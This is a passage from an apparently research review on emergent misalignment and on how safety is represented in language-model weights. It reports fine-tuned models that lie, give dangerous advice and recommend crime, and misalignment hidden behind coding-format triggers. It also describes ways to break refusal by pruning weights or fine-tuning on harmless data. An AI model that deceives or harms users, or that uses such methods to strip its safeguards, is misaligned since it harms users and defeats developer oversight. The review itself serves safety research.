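Training can also link capability errors and safety failures, even if they use different components. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Unlike a jailbreak, it can appear when the user asks something harmless. A tendency to give users whatever they ask for, which *H-Neurons* proposes as a common cause, wouldn't lead a model to volunteer harmful answers.

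### Wrong advice in eight subjects

Insecure code is an unusual kind of error because it can look like sabotage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested whether more ordinary wrong answers have the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested the copies on 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Ten of the prompts concerned health, so the test was partly related to the training of the models given health answers.

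An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it was merely wrong. Training on every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list of ideas with robbery and fraud.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones. The difference may come partly from the scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers produced more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader treated as incoherent and the researchers resampled.

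Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Because this model had few refusals to lose, emergent misalignment can't consist only of losing refusals.

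Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned even though a reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example. Some of its written reasoning mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". They suggest that broad misalignment is easy to reach because the model already has a representation of it.

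### From 2.1 million features to ten

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature i,

Δᵢ = average activation after − average activation before.

They ranked the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o along each of these at a fixed strength and selected those that produced the most misalignment. For those, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Ten features remained. Adding any of them made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

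The researchers interpreted each feature by reading the text that activated it most. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Several others activate on sarcasm, including mock advice and descriptions of what not to do.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers, because that makes the training examples more probable. The model then also shows more of those characters' other behaviour.

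The toxic persona feature's activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. It rose even when 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It is unclear whether the feature also causes capability errors. Steering along it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making more factual mistakes, while steering along one of the sarcasm features did cause factual mistakes. In a separate experiment, though, the toxic persona feature made the model invent more facts about events that happened after its training data ended.

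A model should decline to answer questions about such events, whereas it can retrieve the answer to an ordinary factual question. The feature may therefore make the model less likely to decline while leaving its knowledge intact. But a dishonest character would also bluff about things it didn't know, so the result fits either explanation.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering along one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

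They also steered along 50 random features in each model, drawn from those that had risen most. In the three models with reported averages, the random features produced misalignment of 0.2 per cent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features. This control, which many of the steering experiments on refusal lack, makes general damage an unlikely explanation here. Still, only a fifth of the selected features induced misalignment, and how much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered.

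In a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment rate from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. This could mean that admitting uncertainty and behaving well depend on related features, or that strengthening any feature typical of a polite assistant moves the model back towards its usual behaviour.

### Error or apparent intent

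Betley and colleagues ran a control that bears on why wrong answers have this effect. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Writing the code then no longer suggested malice, and models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

A rough probability model shows why the request might matter. Suppose that a malicious character is L times as likely as an ordinary assistant to give each training answer. After n independent answers,

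odds of malicious character = prior odds × Lⁿ.

With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and L = 1.5, twenty answers raise the odds to about 3 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code, an ordinary assistant would write it too, so L is close to 1 and the odds barely change. This calculation fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, though it isn't literally what fine-tuning does.

The control can also produce some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and confirmed that it was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but when they wrapped the same questions in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3 per cent. Stating a good purpose therefore prevents most of the effect, but some of it can remain without showing up on ordinary questions.

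More evidence comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil or sycophancy. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced the method for finding them, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Researchers prompt a model to express a trait and then to suppress it, and a judge discards the replies that don't follow the prompt. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets, the same calculation that gave the refusal direction. *Persona Vectors* found that fine-tuning a model on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made it more inclined to evil.

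Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) built on that finding in *Knowingly Wrong*. They had a model write wrong solutions to arithmetic word problems and rewrite them to be more and more wrong, then sorted the solutions into five levels of severity. For a problem whose answer is 108, one solution from the mildest level gave 110, while one from the worst level garbled the problem and gave 240. When Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on the mildest level, 4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the worst level, the figure was over 60 per cent, and the model lost little general capability.

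Training on wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sport had similar effects. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with how strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. After training, the model gave wrong free-form answers but still assigned more probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions.

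So training on plausible mistakes seems mostly to teach a model to make mistakes, while training on answers it strongly disbelieves teaches it something closer to lying. This doesn't fit well with the OpenAI result, in which subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. Perhaps GPT-4o disbelieved both kinds, and the way the grader treated absurd answers hid some of the obvious errors' effect.

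In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, refusals disappeared at the mildest level of wrongness, whereas misalignment kept rising as the answers became more wrong. Loss of refusals and misalignment can therefore occur separately.

Very wrong answers also look more deliberate, so the effect of disbelief is hard to isolate. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried to isolate it by training models on two sets of answers for each of 12 false facts. A model wrote one set under instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. It wrote the other from a description of a world in which the fact was true. The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning, leaving only questions and answers. Training on the instructed answers caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

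They used a truth probe to measure how far each trained model still believed the true version:

belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. Among models trained on the instructed version, this belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. But belief wasn't the whole explanation. For the same remaining belief in the truth, models trained on the coherent story became less misaligned as well.

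Both sets of false answers scored higher than true ones on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and by similar amounts, so the vectors did not show which set would do more harm. A hallucination vector can therefore distinguish false training data from true data without showing whether the false data will make a model malicious.

The harmfulness of an answer is also an imperfect guide to how much misalignment it causes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had a misalignment rate of about 45 per cent after training on bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed the rate little. Removing the fifth that the researchers estimated to be most influential lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing the fifth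 that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples varied from model to model.

Fine-tuning seems to produce this effect even when the training data contains neither errors nor malice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, obtained it by fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The persona explanation can account for this if such tastes suggest a perverse character, but it then risks being compatible with any result.

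### Errors that people actually made

If intent matters, honest human mistakes should be fairly harmless as training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories and on poor answers that people had written to mathematics and general questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. The models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time. Training on flawed human data was only slightly and inconsistently more harmful than training on good human data, and it did not strongly activate the toxic persona feature.

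This looks like good evidence that ordinary errors aren't enough to produce malicious behaviour, but the form of the data may matter more than whether its content is harmless. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the persona features they had identified, and found text about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on versions that kept the human writing produced at most 4.6 per cent misalignment, and in that case 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4 per cent and remained mostly coherent when fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages.

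So human text can fail to cause emergent misalignment even when its content is sinister. Human mistakes might have a weak effect because their style or format differs from the model's own output. Rewriting honest human errors in a model's style, without making them look deliberate, would test this. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal changes to some of their human data, and both incoherence and misalignment fell. This is mild evidence that the human mistakes themselves were not the cause.

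### How easily the behaviour reverses

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. They took the GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. That makes 140 examples, though they give the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Afterwards, 0.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned.

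The model repaired with health advice had almost stopped behaving maliciously, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. If the same mechanism had to produce both the malicious behaviour and the original coding error, the repair should have reduced them together.

Fine-tuning on benign data may also repair a model less completely than ordinary tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations, which brought misalignment on ordinary questions close to zero. When they asked for answers in the form of code, 0.41 per cent were misaligned. When they instead trained on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent benign data, misalignment was below 0.4 per cent on ordinary questions but 22.3 per cent with the coding format. They conclude that models can learn a misaligned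 character that appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data.

### Is there a general misalignment direction?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets develop nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues dispute that this direction is general. In Olmo-3.1-32B, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but ablating the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.3 per cent.

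The format of the data explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had an average cosine of only 0.46. Together, these results are strong evidence against a single direction controlling every case. The increase to 15.3 per cent is harder to interpret, since the two directions were almost perpendicular. Ablating random directions would help show whether the insecure-code direction was special or the model was easily disturbed.

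Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured the distance of a prompt as

d = 1 − cos(x, μ),

where x is the original model's activation on the prompt and μ is its average activation on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil their answers were to 822 new prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and evil had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so closer prompts drew worse answers. In the models before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

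The −0.73 describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise. In the simplest case, if single prompts have a correlation of r with independent noise, groups of 20 have a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20).

A correlation of −0.23 at the level of single prompts would be enough to give −0.73. The −0.73 also comes from the layer that predicted best for each model. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and these also leave more room for an evil answer. Distance probably predicts where misalignment appears, but much less precisely for a single prompt than −0.73 suggests.

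Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is unlike adopting an evil persona, because models they had simply told to be evil showed no such pattern. This part of the argument is weak. The average correlation for those models was −0.08, but it combines strong correlations in opposite directions, −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Distance helps explain which prompts get bad answers, and it fits the finding that coding cues bring misalignment back. It doesn't explain why a model trained on bad car advice recommends crime rather than just giving poor financial advice, but persona features may explain that. Wang and colleagues needed ten features with different effects on behaviour, so their account doesn't require a single direction.

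### Misalignment and lost capability

Fine-tuning on wrong answers might simply make a model worse at everything, and a damaged model can sound malicious. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, separated the two by measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour alongside capability. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured

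Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the change in capability in percentage points.

| Model | Hallucination | Deception | Dangerous content | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
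| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.262 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |

Lost capability may explain some of the result for Ministral, but not the results for Llama or Qwen3-8B. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on bad examples made all the tested models more dishonest and deceptive.

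Hallucination and dangerous content rose together, with a correlation of about 0.95 across the eight models. A shared mechanism would produce this correlation, but so would the same fine-tuning changing some models more than others. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because its unusual architecture prevented the fine-tuning method from modifying large parts of the network.

The behaviours do not always increase together. Training on bad examples made Gemma-4-31B much more deceptive without making it hallucinate more. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored the same on the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. In 68 per cent of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

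### A link formed in training

Even if training on one kind of failure produces the other, the two may not share a mechanism when they occur. An ordinary model that gets a sum wrong has usually had no fine-tuning on wrong answers, and none of this work shows that the toxic persona feature is active when it makes the mistake. The feature is active during some jailbreaks, but that doesn't show that those jailbreaks depend on it. Ablating the feature in an unmodified model during jailbreaks, sums and factual questions would test whether jailbreaks and ordinary errors depend on it.

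The link between wrong answers and malicious behaviour probably forms between things the model has already learned. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model towards traits such as evil, although their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. Fine-tuning on wrong answers could therefore strengthen a character available since early in pretraining, much as safety training seems to have attached refusal to an existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

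This kind of link depends on the training data. The same insecure code produced far less misalignment when users had asked for it, and the same false facts produced less when they came from a coherent story. If ordinary errors and jailbreaks both depended on a shared component, it would be present whichever version of the data the developers had used.

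## Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Any component that both jailbreaks and ordinary errors depend on would have to be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some researchers have broken a model's safety by removing small sets of weights, while leaving most of its abilities intact. Others have searched for a part of the weights that serves safety alone and found none, which is compatible with the first result.

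### Removing the weights behind refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two Llama-2 chat models. They gave each weight w the score

|w · ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the model's loss on a set of example replies. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on replies to ordinary instructions. They then took the weights that ranked high for refusal and left out any that also ranked high for ordinary replies. Setting the remainder to zero, less than 3 per cent of all weights, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent.

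Leaving out the common weights was essential. Removing the top safety weights without this exclusion lowered average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and comprehension from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal therefore also matter for reasoning and comprehension.

The accuracy expected from guessing also matters for the main result. Wei and colleagues treat accuracy above 0.5 as largely preserved, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 removes about 40 per cent of the model's margin over guessing. Their other method, which did better, splits each weight matrix into up to 4,096 components, called ranks, and removes the part of the safety ranks that is perpendicular to the ranks most important for ordinary replies. In one case, changing fewer than 100 ranks (about 2.5 per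 cent) led the model to comply with 71 per cent of plainly harmful requests, while accuracy stayed at 0.58. They counted any reply without a recognised refusal phrase as compliance, so the true rate may be lower.

Similar results exist for other components. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that ablating a few attention heads made Llama-2 much less safe with little loss of helpfulness. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), masking safety neurons in a recent Qwen model reduced general ability about as much as masking random neurons from the same layers, but reduced safety far more.

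### Neurons that serve both safety and helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much their activations had changed on the same text. They then ran the earlier model and, at every token, replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with those from the safety-trained model. Changing about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 per cent, recovered over 90 per cent of the safety gain. Changing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect.

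Training models for helpfulness instead of safety changed many of the same neurons. About 15,000 were on both the safety and helpfulness lists. If each list held 20,000 neurons, about 1,100 would overlap by chance in Llama-2. Neurons for reasoning and for extracting information correlated much less with the safety neurons, so the overlap isn't just neurons that any training would change.

Safety and helpfulness required different activations of the shared neurons. Giving a safety-trained model the activations of a helpfulness-trained one made it more helpful and less safe, and the reverse exchange did the opposite. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often accompanies safety training. But they measured both qualities on BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. A more helpful answer to a harmful question is usually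 less safe, so some of the trade-off comes from the test. The trade-off also concerns willingness to help more than accuracy, so the weaker correlation with reasoning neurons is better evidence about capability errors.

### Weights that produce harmful answers

A model that has stopped refusing still has to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that support this step. They used nearly the same score but kept its sign, which distinguishes weights that make a harmful answer more likely from those that make it less likely. They again spared weights important for ordinary instructions.

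Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. Removing weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

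Some of the effect came from extra caution, since the pruned models refused harmless finance questions more often. But even when the researchers disabled refusal, the pruned models gave fewer harmful answers and often produced incoherent text instead.

The weights for harmful answers barely overlapped with those for answering TriviaQA questions. This is evidence against a shared mechanism for harmful compliance and factual recall, but both sets exclude weights needed to follow ordinary instructions, where overlap was most likely. It is also weak evidence about hallucination, because the model may use different weights to invent an answer than to give a correct one.

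Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, but they found no set of weights whose removal impaired it without also impairing other abilities. Their results therefore provide only half of a double dissociation. They showed that removing weights can impair a model's ability to give harmful answers while preserving its knowledge, but did not show the reverse.

Harmful answers were also easier to separate in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions. In a series of OLMo checkpoints, the separation grew as training progressed, especially after the model learned from human preferences. Safety training may therefore create a distinct place for harmful answers.

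### Searching for a safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests the stronger idea that safety occupies a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that other learning does not affect. Some defences depend on this idea because they block changes within such a subspace to protect safety during fine-tuning. The researchers used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

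They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers, giving an update Δ, and kept only the part of Δ within the candidate subspace. If P projects onto that subspace, the share of the update that remains is

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

This share was about the same for harmful and mathematical updates, and was similar in random subspaces. The alignment directions still had more effect than random ones, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify both useful and harmful behaviour.

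Their scores suggest the two effects are not equal. The table shows the percentage of fine-tuning's full effect that remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions | Mathematics, alignment directions | Mathematics, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 46 | 19 | 43 | 21 |
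| Qwen-2.5 3B | 35 | 4 | 27 | 18 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 32 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 39 | 20 | 35 | 17 |
| Llama-2 7B | 36 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

On average, the alignment directions preserved nearly three times as much harmfulness as random ones, but only about 1.4 times as much mathematical improvement. Individual figures are rough because the gains in mathematics were small (7 points in the largest Qwen model). Still, the alignment directions seem to matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, even though they aren't specific to safety.

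In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the alignment directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Harmfulness fell no faster than when the researchers removed random directions, while accuracy fell faster. This is the most practical evidence against defences that remove alignment directions.

The researchers also compared whole updates. They took the main directions of two updates as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ columns, and measured

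overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For two directions at an angle θ, it is cos² θ. All the updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have been closest to the alignment update it was undoing. That comparison is a little unfair, because the mathematical and harmful updates began from the same model and came from similar short training runs. However, in models trained only for safety, the safety update was closer to the mathematical update than to the harmful one, and the shared starting model and similar training don't explain that result.

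They also applied the same measure to activations, and those from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems. This is compatible with the refusal direction, because the measure is insensitive to any single direction. Two subspaces of 100 dimensions that share 99 directions and differ completely in the last have an overlap of 0.99, even if the last controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a given model, but dispute that such directions form a stable subspace for safety alone. They tested only linear subspaces.

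### Does every dataset lead to the same weights?

A real safety region should be in the same place whichever harmful prompts a researcher uses to find it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding such regions, using ten datasets for each. They could not reproduce one method, which looks for whole layers. For most settings of the other three, 28 to 72 per cent of the weights or neurons found with at least one dataset were found with all ten. After they removed the parts that also matter for ordinary requests, this share usually fell below 40 per cent, and for neurons it was only 14 to 19 per cent.

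They conclude that current methods don't find a stable region. But requiring agreement among ten results is strict. Suppose a region exists and each dataset independently finds 83 per cent of it. All ten would then agree on only about 16 per cent (0.83¹⁰), although any two would overlap by about 71 per cent. The low figures are therefore compatible with a fairly stable region whose edges vary, but they show that freezing the weights found with one dataset could leave others unprotected.

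### Heads where safety training costs accuracy

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, asked where safety training damages other abilities. For each attention head, they computed

C = ½(1 − cos(g₁, g₂)) · exp(H₁ − H₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for safety and for general knowledge. H₁ ranks heads from 0 to 1 by how much silencing them changes general accuracy, and H₂ by how much it changes refusal. A head scores high if the two kinds of training pull it in opposite directions and general accuracy depends on it more than refusal does. They then gave three models the same safety training while updating different heads. Each cell shows average general ability, then average safety, in per cent.

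| Heads updated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| all | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In Qwen and Mistral, updating the high-conflict heads did much more damage than updating random ones, so the conflict seems to be concentrated in those heads. In Llama, the difference was small. Choosing low-conflict heads instead of random ones saved only 2 to 4 points, and most of the improvement over ordinary training came from updating fewer heads.

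Some of the damage was ordinary capability errors. After safety training on all attention heads, one model skipped the intermediate steps in a simple word problem and answered 66 instead of 81. Cai and colleagues updated only the weights that form attention queries, so their result doesn't cover the feed-forward layers, where Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and general ability.

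### A safety vector and a task vector

A model with two weights is enough to show how these findings fit together. Suppose that refusal increases along s = (1, 0) and skill at a harmless task increases along t = (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is −0.6, so they are neither parallel nor perpendicular. If the effects are linear, changing the weights by a vector v changes refusal by s·v and skill by t·v:

| Change to the weights | Refusal | Skill |
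| --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to t | −0.8 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), along t | −0.6 | +1 |
| (0, 0.8), along t without the part along s | 0 | +0.64 |

The first change, which resembles what Wei and colleagues did to the ranks, damages refusal without affecting the task. This is possible whenever the two vectors aren't parallel, but it doesn't imply that learning the task leaves refusal unaffected. The second change, ordinary training on the task, weakens refusal because t has a component that points against s. The third removes that component, which protects refusal but loses 36 per cent of the gain in skill. Ponkshe and colleagues found this kind of trade-off.

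A real model has billions of weights, so many different changes could damage refusal without affecting a given task. Different datasets can therefore lead to different sets of weights that all work. Cavus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hallucination neurons, which can predict and affect a behaviour without being its only location.

### Why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusal

Developers often fine-tune a model on harmless data for a particular use. Training on such data doesn't penalize a loss of refusal. In the example, if refusal starts at 1 and the model needs at least 0.5 to refuse, it will stop refusing once training along t has raised skill by about 0.83.

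In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned two models on 100 harmless examples, either changing all the weights or training a small adapter. Figures are percentages.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Attack success | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | adapter | 2.4 | 68.2 |
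| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all weights | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | adapter | 4.5 | 74.2 |

The attack success rate on a version of Llama with additional safety training rose from zero to 85.7 per cent. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen. Llama, though, lost almost a third of its margin over guessing on MMLU, so general damage may explain part of its result. The adapter prevented the early collapse, but even with it, the rate for Llama reached 44.8 per cent after 5,000 examples.

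Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety usually helped, but not enough. In the Llama version with extra safety training, one such selection gave an attack success rate of 54.2 per cent, compared with 83.0 for random examples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a possible reason. Even if the first updates avoid the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the loss can bend later updates towards those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would multiply it by 16.

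Freezing the safety weights isn't a reliable remedy either. Wei and colleagues froze the two-thirds of Llama-2's weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples. Attacks then succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent without freezing. In the two-weight example, freezing the first weight would have protected refusal completely, but real networks are nonlinear, and training can apparently create new routes around the frozen weights.

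The eroded models seem to have kept much of what they need to refuse. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with only ten safety examples. Making the heavily affected Llama model begin its reply with an apology cut the rate from 85.7 to about 35 per cent without any training. These results suggest that the problem lies more in how the models respond than in whether they can recognise harm. However, ten examples might also teach a model to refuse too often, and multiple-choice tests would hardly detect that.

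In their activation experiment, copying the final layer's activation from the original model restored 96.9 per cent of the original's preference for refusing. As with Oh and Attie's transplanted refusals, this doesn't show where the damage occurred, because copying the final layer would have had this effect wherever in the network the damage was.

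## What each answer implies for robustness training

A few safety examples can restore the refusals that harmless fine-tuning erodes, but an attacker will look for inputs that those examples don't cover. Robustness training tries to make refusals hold under deliberate attack. Which training should work depends on what attacks do inside the model, and there are three main explanations:

| Explanation | What an attack does | Training it recommends |
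| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | stops the model from representing the request as harmful | teach the model to recognise harm in more forms, languages and kinds of conversation |
| Disconnection | leaves the harm signal in place but stops it from causing a refusal | tie the harm signal to refusal |
| Interference | activates unrelated features that overlap with the harm signal and cancel it | pack features less tightly, or train on worst-case disturbances |

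Each explanation could be true of some attacks. Attacks that make requests in Zulu fit the recognition explanation, and the persona attack on Llama fits the disconnection explanation. It is harder to tell which attacks interference explains, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from toy models and image classifiers.

### Features that share the same space

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network misclassify it, although a person would classify it as before. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes exploit patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite their finding that networks classified ordinary images correctly after being trained on altered images, each labelled with the wrong class that the alteration aimed at. The alterations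 must therefore carry some real information about the classes.

Gorton and Lewis explain this by superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so some features must overlap. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one, reading the activations along vⱼ gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

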